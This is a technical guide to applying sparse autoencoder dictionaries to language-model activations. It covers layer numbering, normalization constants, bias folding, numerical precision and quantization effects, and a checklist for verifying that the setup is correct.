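As in the worked example, the encoder accepts any vector of the right length. In Qwen3-8B, each block produces at least seven vectors of 4,096 coordinates per token: two normalized inputs, the concatenated head outputs, the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after attention and after the MLP. The 36 blocks and the embedding therefore produce at least 253 vectors per token that the same dictionary would accept.

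The concatenated heads are on that list because 32 heads of 128 coordinates add up to 4,096. vLLM's Llama code makes the two widths equal by default, since it sets the head size to the residual stream's width divided by the number of heads unless the model specifies a head size. Gemma 3 4B specifies a head size of 256. Its eight heads make a vector of 2,048 coordinates, while its residual stream has 2,560, so confusing these two sites causes an error, although choosing the wrong layer still doesn't.

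Being off by one layer is particularly hard to notice. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so neighboring blocks can have similar outputs, and many of the expected features may still activate when the dictionary is run on the wrong block's output. Catching the error requires a numerical test, such as comparing reconstruction error across neighboring layers.

### What to ask a provider that returns only a layer number

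If a provider labels its activations "layer 12" and says nothing else, they could be the output of block 12. They could also be the output of block 11, if the provider counts blocks from one or uses the index of `hidden_states` or vLLM. The user should ask for:

- the exact model and the software that ran it, with version numbers
- the module or hook name, and whether the tensor is the module's input or output
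- the number of the first block, and whether the embeddings have a number too
- any norm between the end of the block and the returned vector
- any processing of the model's weights
- the order of the layers in the file, if there are several

A complete answer can be short, such as "Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned, raw weights, Hugging Face Transformers 5.10.2, output of the decoder block with index 12, counting from zero, no norm afterwards."

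The user needs the same details about the dictionary, preferably from its configuration file. SAELens stores a hook name and model name with each dictionary and, for some, the matching Hugging Face name. Descriptions written by hand are less reliable. McDougall and colleagues' download page for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B describes one folder as holding SAEs for the 270M base model. Its sample code also requests layer 12 from a set that covers only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The layer 12 dictionaries are in a separate folder that covers every layer.

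If the provider can't say how it numbers the layers, the user can request layer 0 for an ordinary sentence in which one token occurs twice. Gemma, Llama and Qwen add position information inside the attention layers, so a token's embedding is the same wherever it occurs. The first block's output also depends on earlier tokens, so it will normally differ between the two occurrences. If the two returned vectors for that token are identical, layer 0 is the embedding and "layer 12" is the output of block 11.

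## Applying normalization constants and biases

An activation from the right hook site may still be at the wrong scale for the encoder. Most publishers divide activations by some number before training on them. Some then adjust the trained weights so that users can pass in raw activations, while others leave the division to the user.

### Why trainers rescale activations

Raw activation norms can differ by several orders of magnitude between the layers and hook sites of one model, according to Google DeepMind. This makes training settings hard to reuse, because the training loss adds a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, which scale differently. If all activations double, the squared reconstruction error quadruples, while a penalty on the number of active features stays the same and a penalty on the sum of the feature values (an L1 penalty) only doubles. The same penalty strength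 therefore gives a denser dictionary where norms are large. The forum post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the residual stream had larger norms and much higher loss in deeper layers.

Rescaling activations lets a trainer use the same settings for every autoencoder. But the encoder's biases and thresholds are fixed, so they only work on activations at the scale used in training.

### The conventions in use

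For both generations of Gemma Scope, the trainers divided every activation by one constant, chosen so that the mean squared norm became 1:

C = √(E‖x‖²)

McDougall and colleagues computed a separate constant for each layer in their crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders.

Anthropic ties the constant to the model's width. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the trainers scale the dataset so that the mean norm equals √n, where n is the number of coordinates. This amounts to dividing by

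s = E‖x‖ / √n

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which describes JumpReLU dictionaries, gives the same rule. *Llama Scope* (He et al.) also uses it, written as a multiplier, √n / E‖x‖. This formula uses the average norm over tokens, although one sentence in the paper could suggest that each token was scaled to a norm of √n.

These two rules give very different constants. If a model's activations have 4,096 coordinates and each has a norm of 100, the Gemma Scope rule divides them by 100, leaving a norm of 1. Anthropic's rule divides them by about 1.56, leaving a norm of 64. A user who applies the wrong rule gives the autoencoder inputs that are too large or too small by a factor of 64.

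In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI normalized each token's activation vector separately for their GPT-2 and GPT-4 autoencoders. They subtracted the mean of the vector's coordinates, then divided the result by its norm. For example, (3, 4) becomes (−0.5, 0.5) and then about (−0.71, 0.71).

Other trainers don't rescale at all; Delisle and Tan, for example, only subtracted the mean activation of their training data. A single release can also mix conventions. *olmo 3 7b think saes*, a set of dictionaries on Hugging Face, has raw and layer-normalized versions for the same model. Both take vectors of 4,096 coordinates, so the user has to check each file's normalization setting to tell them apart.

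SAELens has four options for this, under the name `normalize_activations`:

| Setting | What it does to an activation |
|---|---|
| `none` | leaves it unchanged |
| `expected_average_only_in` | multiplies it by one constant that makes the average norm √n |
| `constant_norm_rescale` | scales each token to a norm of √n |
| `layer_norm` | subtracts each token's coordinate mean, then divides by its standard deviation |

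SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* recommends the second option for matching Anthropic's setup. The last option resembles OpenAI's method but gives a different scale. It divides by the standard deviation, which leaves a norm of about √n (27.7 for GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates), whereas Gao and colleagues describe a norm of 1 for OpenAI's method. The release's own code is the place to check which scale it uses.

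### Folding the constant into the weights

Suppose a publisher trained a dictionary on x/s. For a raw activation x, the full calculation is

f = σ(W_enc x/s + b_enc)

x̂ = s (W_dec f + b_dec)

A publisher can fold s into the weights, so that users never have to apply it. There are two ways to do this.

The publisher can divide W_enc by s and multiply W_dec and b_dec by s. The encoder's biases and thresholds don't change, and neither do the feature values.

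Alternatively, the publisher can keep both weight matrices and multiply b_enc, b_dec and the thresholds by s. Every pre-activation is then s times larger, but so is every threshold, so the same features are active. Each has s times its old value:

f′ = s f

x̂ = W_dec f′ + s b_dec = s (W_dec f + b_dec)

The reconstruction is the same either way. This also holds for ReLU and TopK, because multiplying all pre-activations by a positive number doesn't change their signs or order.

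Google DeepMind used the second method for Gemma Scope, and McDougall et al. followed it. He et al. also multiplied the biases and left the weight matrices of their SAEs unchanged. Their formulas omit the JumpReLU threshold, which needs the same factor if they chose the threshold before folding. SAELens saves dictionaries trained with BatchTopK, a variant that fixes the average number of active features over a batch, as JumpReLU dictionaries, so they have thresholds that someone folding by hand could miss. Anthropic's 2025 setup stores the logarithm of each threshold, so multiplying the threshold by s means adding ln s to the stored value.

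The configuration file may show whether the publisher has folded the constant into the weights. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models*, the library that the Llama Scope team maintains, lists a normalization setting called `inference`, which means the weights already include the constant. SAELens saves its estimated constant with intermediate checkpoints and removes it when folding it into the weights, so a checkpoint from the middle of training may still need it.

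Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* names Anthropic's April 2024 update as the starting point for its parameterization, but it gives no normalization constant and doesn't mention folding one into the SAE's weights, so it doesn't make clear whether users need to scale activations themselves.

### What a wrong constant does

In this example, s = 100, and two JumpReLU features each have a bias of −0.05 and a threshold of 0.10. A feature's projection is the dot product of its encoder row with its input. At the correct scale, the two projections are 0.30 and 0.05.

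| Case | Projections | Bias | Threshold | Feature values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User divides x by 100 | 0.30, 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25, 0 |
| Folded by dividing W_enc | 0.30, 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25, 0 |
| Folded by multiplying biases and thresholds | 30, 5 | −5 | 10 | 25, 0 |
| Constant missing | 30, 5 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 29.95, 4.95 |
| Constant applied twice | 0.003, 0.0005 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0, 0 |

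The first three rows are correct. In each, the first feature is active and the second is silent.

Without the normalization constant, both features fire because the biases and thresholds are tiny compared with the projections. Almost any feature with a positive projection becomes active, so a large dictionary can have thousands of active features per token.

If the constant is applied twice, neither feature fires. Double scaling happens when a user divides activations for a dictionary whose weights already include the constant, or when the provider has already divided them without saying so. If the activations shrink close to zero, only features whose bias alone exceeds their threshold still fire, and they fire on every token. If no feature meets this condition, the reconstruction is b_dec.

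With TopK, a user can't detect a missing normalization constant from L0. If K is 1 and two features have correct projections of 0.30 and 0.20 and biases of −0.20 and −0.05, their pre-activations are 0.10 and 0.15, so the dictionary keeps feature 2. Without the constant, the projections are 30 and 20 and the pre-activations are 29.80 and 19.95, so it keeps feature 1. L0 is 1 in both cases. The values are also far too large without the constant, but a user who looks only at which features are active won't see that.

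Applying the constant twice is sometimes easier to notice. The two pre-activations become −0.197 and −0.048. A plain TopK would keep the second even though it is negative, but Gao and colleagues' code also applies a ReLU, which would set it to zero. If L0 is below K on many tokens, the activations may therefore be too small.

### Comparing feature values between releases

The first feature in the table has a value of 0.25 or 25, depending on how the publisher folded in the normalization constant. Published activation strengths can therefore be compared only if they follow the same convention. Anthropic similarly warns that the sum of its feature values depends on its specific normalization.

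Rescaling the decoder columns can also change feature values. Anthropic's 2024 method lets the columns' lengths vary during training, then divides each column by its length and multiplies the matching encoder row and bias by that length. The reconstruction stays the same, but a feature whose column had a length of 3 triples in value. He et al. made the same adjustment.

To compare two releases for the same model and hook site, a user can multiply each feature value by the length of its decoder column. If the weights include the constant, the product is the length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction, in the units of the raw activation. Suppose the columns in the example had length 1 during training. Both folding methods then give the same product, since the first stretches the columns to length 100 (0.25 × 100 = 25) and the second leaves them at length 1 (25 × 1 = 25).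 For a dictionary that still needs the constant, the user must also multiply by s.

This comparison puts the values in the same units, but two features can still have different directions and respond to different text.

### The pre-encoder bias

Many trainers subtract the decoder's bias from the activation before encoding it. This is called a pre-encoder bias. With a scaling constant, the encoder becomes

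f = σ(W_enc (x/s − b_dec) + b_enc)

The subtraction shifts each pre-activation by a fixed amount, so a publisher can fold it into the encoder's bias. Under the second folding method, the new bias is

b_enc′ = s b_enc − s W_enc b_dec

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope encoders take the raw activation, so a user should subtract nothing from it first. In SAELens, the setting `apply_b_dec_to_input` controls whether the encoder subtracts the decoder bias from its input. Gao and colleagues' TopK encoder subtracts a pre-encoder bias and has no separate b_enc.

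A mistake here can be hard to notice. In the worked example from the first section, b_dec was (0.1, −0.2), and the ReLU encoder turned (3, 4) into (0, 1, 5). If the publisher had trained that dictionary with a pre-encoder bias and not folded it into the encoder bias, the correct input would be (2.9, 4.2) and the correct feature values (0, 1.2, 5.1). Both inputs activate the same two features, and the wrong values don't look unusual. In a real dictionary, b_dec can be much larger relative to the activations, which can make the error larger.

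In the formula above, b_dec is in scaled units, so the user has to divide the activation by s before subtracting b_dec. A folded release contains s b_dec instead, which is in raw units. Subtracting s b_dec from an activation already divided by 100 would make the shift 100 times too large.

If the trainers also subtracted the mean activation of their dataset, as Delisle and Tan did, the user needs that vector too and can fold it into the biases in the same way.

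### Why per-token normalization can't be folded

The constant s can be folded into the weights because it is the same for every token. OpenAI's method divides each token's centered vector by that vector's norm, so the divisor varies by token and can't be folded into fixed weights.

Subtracting the coordinate mean isn't the obstacle, because it is a linear operation that a publisher could build into W_enc. The division is. Write P for the matrix that subtracts the mean, and r for the norm of Px. With ReLU,

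f = ReLU(W_enc Px/r + b_enc) = (1/r) ReLU(W_enc Px + r b_enc)

The right-hand side uses the undivided activation, but its bias grows with r, so tokens with different norms would need different biases. OpenMOSS notes that normalizing by one constant for the whole dataset keeps the encoder's pre-activations linear.

A user of such a dictionary therefore has to normalize each token's activation before encoding it. The user also has to save the token's norm and coordinate mean, because converting the reconstruction back into a raw activation requires multiplying it by the norm and then adding the mean. If the provider returns only normalized vectors, the user can compute the feature values but not the reconstruction in raw units.

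Per-token normalization discards the activation's length, as the model's own norms do, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) produce identical feature values. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries also subtract the coordinate mean, so their feature values should be the same whether or not the activations come from TransformerLens's older loader, which centers them.

### Scaling for transcoders

A transcoder's input and target are different tensors, so each can have its own normalization constant. He et al. scaled both to an average norm of √n, using the multipliers S_in and S_out. To fold these multipliers into the transcoder's parameters, they divided the encoder's bias by S_in and the decoder's bias by S_out, and multiplied the decoder's weights by S_in/S_out.

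Google DeepMind divided both the inputs and the targets of its Gemma 2 transcoders by a single constant, √n, where n is the dimension of the input vector. Every input vector had a norm of √n because Google DeepMind had first folded the learned weights of the normalization layer before the MLP into the MLP's weights, as TransformerLens does with `fold_ln=True`. These transcoders have no pre-encoder bias.

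A user of the Gemma 2 transcoders needs the norm's output without its learned weights. Google DeepMind's loading code turns on `fold_ln`. With the model's raw weights, each coordinate of the transcoder's input would be wrong by a different factor, which no single constant could correct.

It is less clear what the Gemma 3 transcoders need. McDougall and colleagues define the input as the residual stream just after the norm and don't mention moving the norm's learned weights, but they say they largely kept the earlier method and describe only the differences. A user should compute the reconstruction error with and without the learned weights and keep whichever version gives the lower error.

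### Estimating a missing constant

If the publisher doesn't give the constant, the user can often estimate it from a sample of activations. The sample should come from the same model, hook site and kind of text used to train the autoencoder, and it should exclude the positions that the publisher excluded.

Checking the norms of the returned activations before applying a constant can show whether they are already normalized. If every vector has the same norm, someone has already normalized each token. If the mean squared norm is close to 1, or the mean norm is close to √n, the provider may have already applied a normalization constant.

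Otherwise, the user can compute C and s from the formulas above, then encode the sample using raw activations, activations divided by C, and activations divided by s. The comparison includes raw activations because the weights may already include the constant. A wrong scale usually shows up in both L0 and the reconstruction error with ReLU or JumpReLU, but with TopK the user has to rely mainly on the reconstruction error.

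An approximate estimate is enough. Suppose the user in the earlier example divides by 105 instead of 100. The active feature's value falls from 0.25 to about 0.24. Only features very close to their thresholds switch off, such as one with a correct projection of 0.155, whose pre-activation drops from 0.105 to 0.098. The sample can also be small. If norms typically vary by 20% around their mean, 1,000 independent tokens give the mean to within about 0.6%. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so it is better to sample from many texts.

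Outliers are a bigger problem, especially for C, which depends on squared norms. If 99% of tokens have a norm of 100 and 1% have a norm of 10,000, the mean norm is 199 and the root mean square is about 1,005. Both should be 100 if the trainers excluded the outliers. For Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan's variance figures imply that leaving the BOS token in a sample of short texts would make C roughly five times too large. Dropping the first position solves this for Llama but, as noted earlier, not for Qwen-2.5-7B.

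If the publisher trained the dictionary on a base model, the normalization constant is calculated from that model's activations. A user who estimates it from the chat version instead will shrink the activations too much if the chat version's norms are higher. The user can run the base version to get the estimate if its weights are open, but otherwise only the provider can.

Per-token normalization has no constant to estimate, so the user can only try it and see whether the reconstruction improves. A crosscoder trained like those in Gemma Scope 2 has one constant per layer, and the user would need to estimate all of them.

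### The activations that Qwen-Scope left out

The *Qwen-Scope* paper does not describe a scaling constant. The trainers used the norm filter described earlier to stabilize the reconstruction objective, because a few extreme activations can dominate the squared error.

Delisle and Tan's results suggest that raw activations are the right input for these dictionaries. They measured an FVU between 0.21 and 0.33 at the three layers they tested in Qwen3-8B-Base, after removing activations whose norm was more than ten times the median. They don't mention rescaling, and a badly wrong scale probably wouldn't give errors that low.

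The results are much worse on the activations that the trainers removed. At layer 7, with K = 50, the FVU over all tokens was 1.02, which is slightly worse than always predicting the mean. Filtering out 0.8% of the activations lowered it to 0.24. At layer 30, the filter raised the FVU from 0.07 to 0.28, because the massive activations had been masking the error on ordinary tokens.

Delisle and Tan also trained their own dictionaries with and without such a filter, using a cutoff of ten times the median norm. These are their FVU figures:

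| Model | All tokens, no filter in training | All tokens, filter in training | Ordinary tokens, no filter in training | Ordinary tokens, filter in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.004 | 3.53 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.009 | 0.080 | 0.129 | 0.128 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.044 | 6.44 | 0.174 | 0.172 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.315 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

On ordinary tokens, the filter made little difference in three of the models and increased the error somewhat in Qwen-2.5-7B. Across all tokens, the error was at least eight times as large with the filter, and about 800 times as large for GPT-2.

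A user of Qwen-Scope should therefore record the feature values at extreme positions as missing, not as zero. If the user writes reconstructions back into the model, leaving the original activations in place at those positions avoids feeding it the worst reconstructions. When Delisle and Tan wrote reconstructions back into GPT-2, its prediction loss was 4.11 with the ordinary dictionary and 5.32 with the one trained on filtered data.

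## Choosing numerical precision and handling quantized models

Even a correctly scaled activation contains rounding errors, because computers store each number with a limited number of digits. Rounding can enter in four places:

- the model's weights, which providers often compress, or quantize, to 8 or 4 bits each to save memory
- the forward pass, the calculation that turns tokens into activations
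- the format in which the provider returns the activations
- the dictionary's own arithmetic

A label such as "4-bit" is ambiguous unless the provider says whether it describes the stored weights, the arithmetic, or the saved activations. Many programs store weights in 4 bits but convert them back to 16 bits for each multiplication, and the provider may save the activations in a 32-bit file. Which values are rounded matters a great deal. In the experiments below, rounding activations to 6 bits left almost every feature intact, while rounding another model's weights to 6 bits left only half of the features intact.

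### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its range, and a mantissa that holds its digits. Three formats are common:

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between values from 256 to 512 | 300.7 becomes | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 0.00003 | 300.70001 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 300.75 | 65,504 |
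| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 300 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The gap between adjacent representable numbers doubles at each power of two, so the relative rounding error stays about the same, at most 0.4% in bf16 and 0.05% in fp16 for ordinary values.

fp16 is more precise than bf16, but its ceiling is low enough to cause trouble. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran Gemma-3-4B in fp16 and got only NaN ("not a number") after blocks 17, 26 and 34, because the activations had exceeded 65,504. The same model worked in bf16.

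A provider that runs the model in bf16 can cause an overflow by converting the activations to fp16 before sending them. Any coordinate too large for fp16 becomes infinite, which makes the feature values for that token useless. Massive activations are the most likely to overflow. Because fp16 has more mantissa bits than bf16, all other values convert exactly, except very small ones.

Converting bf16 to fp32 is exact, but it doesn't restore the digits lost in rounding to bf16. A user can detect this conversion because a bf16 number is the first half of an fp32 number. If the last 16 bits of every returned fp32 value are zero, the values were in bf16 at some point.

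### How a small error flips a feature

A rounding error, like a slightly wrong normalization constant, barely changes most feature values but can switch off a feature whose pre-activation is just above its threshold. For example, if a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 5, an error of −0.04 lowers its pre-activation from 5.02 to 4.98, and the feature's value drops from 5.02 to 0.

Under TopK, one error can change two features. If K is 2 and the pre-activations are 9.00, 5.02 and 5.00, the dictionary keeps the first two. If an error lowers the second to 4.98, the third replaces it, so one feature falls from 5.02 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 5.00. Errors like this have less effect under ReLU, because its cutoff is zero and a feature that crosses it has a tiny value.

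*How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) tested this explanation on a TopK dictionary. For each feature, Yeung measured the margin between its pre-activation and the largest one that TopK left out, then combined the margins with the typical size of the rounding error to predict which features would change most. Across 11 storage formats, the predicted and measured rankings had a median correlation of 0.98. A user can compute the same margins and treat selected features with small margins as uncertain.

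### The frozen-dictionary test

Yeung's main experiment for users of a supplied dictionary encodes two versions of the same activations with one unchanged dictionary. The dictionary had 12,288 features and K = 32, and Yeung had trained it on fp32 activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small. For each feature, Yeung calculated the correlation between its values on the original activations and on the altered ones, over 500,000 tokens that were not in the training data. The results cover features active on more than 0.1% of tokens:

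| Change to the activations | Bytes per token | Mean correlation | Features above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in fp16 | 1,536 | 0.99997 | 100.0% |
| Stored in bf16 | 1,536 | 0.9998 | 100.0% |
| Computed in a bf16 forward pass, stored in fp32 | 3,072 | 0.998 | not reported |
| Stored in 8 bits | 772 | 0.996 | 100.0% |
| Stored in 6 bits | 580 | 0.983 | 99.9% |
| Stored in 4 bits | 388 | 0.840 | 36.7% |
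| Standardized, then stored in 4 bits | 388 | 0.985 | not reported |

Both errors are small, but the bf16 forward pass introduces more error than bf16 storage because it rounds after many steps of the calculation, while storage rounds only once.

Plain 4-bit storage fails because each token has a single scale, set by its largest coordinate. The format has 15 levels, from −7 to 7. If the largest coordinate is 70, the levels are 10 apart, and every coordinate between −5 and 5 becomes zero. A few of GPT-2's coordinates are much larger than the rest, so most of the levels go unused.

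Yeung fixed this by standardizing each coordinate before rounding, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over a sample of tokens. The file stays the same size, but the receiver also needs those means and standard deviations to reverse the step. Without standardizing, results were even worse in the larger Pythia-1.4B, where the mean correlation was 0.56 at layer 8 and 0.16 at layer 16. With standardizing and a random rotation, it was 0.987 at both layers. On GPT-2, the rotation made no detectable difference.

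This could matter to a remote user with a slow connection. At 4 bits per number, the 268 MB vLLM file in the earlier example would take up about 67 MB. But 8 bits would already halve the file, and an 8-bit format is much harder to get wrong.

A correlation of 0.998 is only meaningful if the comparison could have produced a low one. A bug that compares a file with itself, for example, would always give a perfect score. Yeung therefore ran two checks after every code change. Comparing the activations with themselves had to give exactly 1, and shifting one copy by a single token had to lower the correlation sharply. The shift reduced it to the 0.15–0.38 mentioned earlier. Users can easily run both checks on their own data. The second also shows that a one-token alignment error lowers the correlation far more than 16-bit rounding does.

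The test covered only the residual streams of two fairly small models and did not include 8-bit floating-point formats. The 16-bit results have a wide enough margin that the advice would change only if larger models behaved very differently. The 4-bit results are less certain because they depend on how large a model's outliers are.

### Why retraining gives much worse numbers

In the same paper, Yeung trained a new dictionary on the fp16 copy and found a close match in it for only 60.6% of the original features. This figure is less alarming in context, because the original dictionary had worked almost perfectly on that copy.

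The low figure comes mostly from the training process. Yeung also changed about 15,000 of the 15 billion stored values by the smallest step that fp32 allows, and retraining recovered only 70.5% of the features. Retraining on unchanged data with a new random seed recovered 23%.

Small differences matter most early in training. In one run of 8,000 steps, changing only the first batch by one part in ten million reduced the match to 64.7%. The same change at step 4,000 left it at 99.9%. Each training step builds on the previous one, so an early difference has more steps in which to grow.

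When someone only encodes activations with an existing dictionary, a numerical error passes through one matrix multiplication and one cutoff, with no training steps in which it could grow. The frozen-dictionary test measures the effect of this error directly, and Yeung recommends the test for people who only run existing dictionaries. The retraining results are relevant to publishers deciding how to store their training data.

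### Models with quantized weights

Rounding the weights is riskier than rounding the returned activations, because the errors enter every block before the hook site. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measured the effect on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For Gemma, Duan used a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 features at layer 12 and ran the original and rounded models on the same 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Duan rounded each weight to the nearest level, with one scale per output channel of a weight matrix, and kept the embeddings and normalization weights at full precision.

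Duan counted a feature as surviving if its values in the two models correlated above 0.9, and as damaged if they correlated below 0.5. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.

| Bits per weight | Gemma features surviving | Gemma features damaged | Change in Gemma's perplexity | Pythia features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% |
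| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% |

At 6 bits, about half of Gemma's features fell below the survival cutoff, but none counted as damaged. They still activated on roughly the same text, though their values were less reliable. Such features may be good enough for finding relevant passages, but not for comparing a feature's strength across models.

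Features with the highest peak values were the most likely to survive. At 6 bits, 92% of Gemma's features in the top quarter by peak value survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. In Pythia at 6 bits, survival also fell with depth, from 99.95% of features at layer 2 to 62.4% at layer 4, which is consistent with errors building up from block to block.

Duan's main finding is that 7-bit rounding improved Gemma's perplexity while degrading 18.7% of the features. The improvement appeared with two ways of measuring perplexity and on five text samples, but the baseline perplexity is suspiciously high. It was 458.5 for the full-precision model with short blocks of text and 46.4 with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured 8.73 for the same model on the same dataset, with a BOS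 token at the start of every window.

A missing BOS token might explain the gap, because omitting it strongly changes Gemma-2-2B's activations. Whatever the cause, the model was predicting text unusually badly, so the improvement at 7 bits may not occur in normal use. Gemma's survival rates could be affected too, but Pythia's survival rates declined in much the same way, and its perplexity got worse at every step.

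The exact percentages probably don't apply to deployed models. Duan tested two small models, and popular methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounded weights more carefully. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that 4-bit GPTQ weights raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B-Base only from 19.9 to 20.3. They did not measure how many features survived, which can't be determined from low perplexity alone. A user of a 4-bit model should compare the features of interest with those from the original weights before relying on them.

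### Models that also quantize their activations

Some serving systems also round the vectors that pass between a model's layers. The model then continues its calculation with the rounded vectors, unlike when activations are compressed only for delivery.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the input of every linear layer to 4 bits in four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. At the best settings they found for each model, perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on questions the models had to answer from memory fell by 10–23%. The models lost mostly rare facts. These results are stronger evidence than Duan's that perplexity understates the damage, because the full-precision models were working normally.

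A separate experiment tested the effect of rounding the residual stream at one block before encoding it with dictionaries that included Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope. Rounding to 4 bits lowered feature values by about 2.3% overall, while random noise of the same size as the rounding error raised them by about 2.2%. Rounding turns small coordinates into zeros, which removes part of the signal. Noise pushes some silent features above zero but can't push any below zero, so the total rises.

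The drop is small, but averaging over more tokens won't remove it. If a user compares a quantized model with a full-precision one, many features may look weaker only because of the rounding. Comparing two texts on the same model at the same settings is safer.

Many systems reduce the damage by rotating the vectors before rounding them, which spreads large values across all the coordinates. Some tools build this rotation into the weights, so the residual stream is rotated too. Apart from rounding, this doesn't change the model's predictions or the lengths of the activation vectors, but the dictionary's encoder rows no longer match the coordinates. The provider has to reverse the rotation before returning the activations.

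Large changes in precision are easy to detect with a trusted reference run. *DiFR* (2025) compares compact summaries of activations from two runs. This comparison detected 4-bit model quantization within about 4 tokens. Detecting when only the model's stored attention data was rounded to 8-bit floating point could take 16 to 20 tokens.

### Why two identical requests can give different activations

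Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16, where values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If either small number is added to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and so does the sum after adding the other.

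Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU programs choose how to split their sums based on the size of the input. The same request can therefore give slightly different activations depending on the other requests in its batch.

Khatri changed only the batch size and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. In bf16, the median difference was 1.3% of the activation's length for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0% for Qwen3-8B and 0.5% for Gemma-3-4B. Gemma's difference was slightly larger than the one between fp32 and bf16 at a fixed batch size. In fp16, the differences for Llama and Qwen were about an eighth as large, and in fp32 at least 99.9% of their activations were identical to the last bit.

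Khatri tested the effect on probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, and only 0.076% of their decisions on prompts changed across all the settings compared. Dictionaries have many more cutoffs than probes, so some features will switch between active and inactive. In Yeung's experiments on GPT-2, adding 1% random noise left a mean feature correlation of 0.9986. A user can measure the variation for a particular provider by sending the same text several times, and then treat any difference within that range as noise.

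Generated text is a bigger problem, because a rounding error can change which token the model picks. In bf16, 25% of Khatri's paired runs with different batch sizes had different tokens at the 20th generated position, even though the model always picked the most likely token. In fp32, none did. Yuan and colleagues also varied the type and number of GPUs. Across 12 setups, one reasoning model's accuracy on a math contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bf16 and did not vary in fp32.

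Once two replies contain different words, their features can't be meaningfully compared position by position. The user can avoid this by generating the reply once and sending the token IDs of the prompt and reply as fixed input in every later run.

### Recommended settings

For the forward pass, bf16 is a sensible default. According to Yeung, Llama Scope's training activations came from a bf16 forward pass. A provider that needs more repeatable results can use LayerCast, a modification of vLLM by Yuan and colleagues that keeps the weights in 16 bits but does all calculations in fp32.

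The dictionary should run in fp32, because doing so takes little compute relative to the language model. Encoding 4,096 coordinates into 65,536 features takes about 270 million multiplications per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion. On Nvidia GPUs, the user should also turn off TF32, a faster mode that cuts the inputs of fp32 multiplications to 10 mantissa bits. Yeung notes that Google DeepMind found almost no change in Gemma Scope's overall quality when both the model and the dictionary ran in bf16, so bf16 is acceptable for a first look at a large dataset.

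| Place | Recommended setting | Acceptable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | the developer's original weights, usually bf16 | 8-bit weights, after checking the features of interest against the original model |
| Forward pass | bf16, with the same hardware and batch size for runs that the user will compare | fp32 for repeatability |
| Returned activations | the format of the forward pass, without conversion | fp16 if no coordinate exceeds 65,504, or standardized 8-bit storage for large files |
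| Dictionary | fp32, with TF32 off | bf16 for a first look |

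## Testing that the dictionary is attached correctly

Wrong tokens, hook sites, scales and precision settings often produce no error message, so a new setup needs testing before anyone interprets its features. The six checks below go roughly from least to most laborious. If one fails, the user should fix the cause before continuing, because the same fault will often distort the later checks.

| Step | Check | Pass | Fail |
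|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shapes, feature count and file | all match the publisher's configuration | any mismatch |
| 2 | Test vectors | same token IDs, and the same active features except a few near their thresholds | different token IDs, or many different features |
| 3 | L0 without the BOS token | within 20% of the published figure | off by half or more |
| 4 | FVU on ordinary tokens | within 25% of the published figure | twice the published figure, or close to 1 |
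| 5 | How often each feature fires | common features fire at about their published rates | common features are silent, or rare ones fire constantly |
| 6 | A few simple features | highest values on the expected words | no response, or highest values on the neighboring words |

These cutoffs are rules of thumb based on the measurements below, not a published standard. If a result falls between pass and fail, the user can repeat the check on text more like the publisher's.

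A Gemma Scope dictionary for the output of block 12 of Gemma 2 2B is a good example because Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists reference figures for it.

### Files and test vectors

This dictionary has 16,384 features and takes activations of 2,304 coordinates. SAELens stores the encoder matrix with one column per feature, so its shape is 2,304 × 16,384, the transpose of W_enc in the equations above. The user should also check the model name, hook name and context length in the loaded configuration. If the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, matches the provider's, the user and the provider have the same weights.

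Written descriptions of a dictionary can conflict. For example, Neuronpedia lists this dictionary's architecture as JumpReLU but its activation function as ReLU. A user who applied ReLU would ignore the thresholds and get too many active features. If the weights file contains a threshold for each feature, the dictionary uses JumpReLU.

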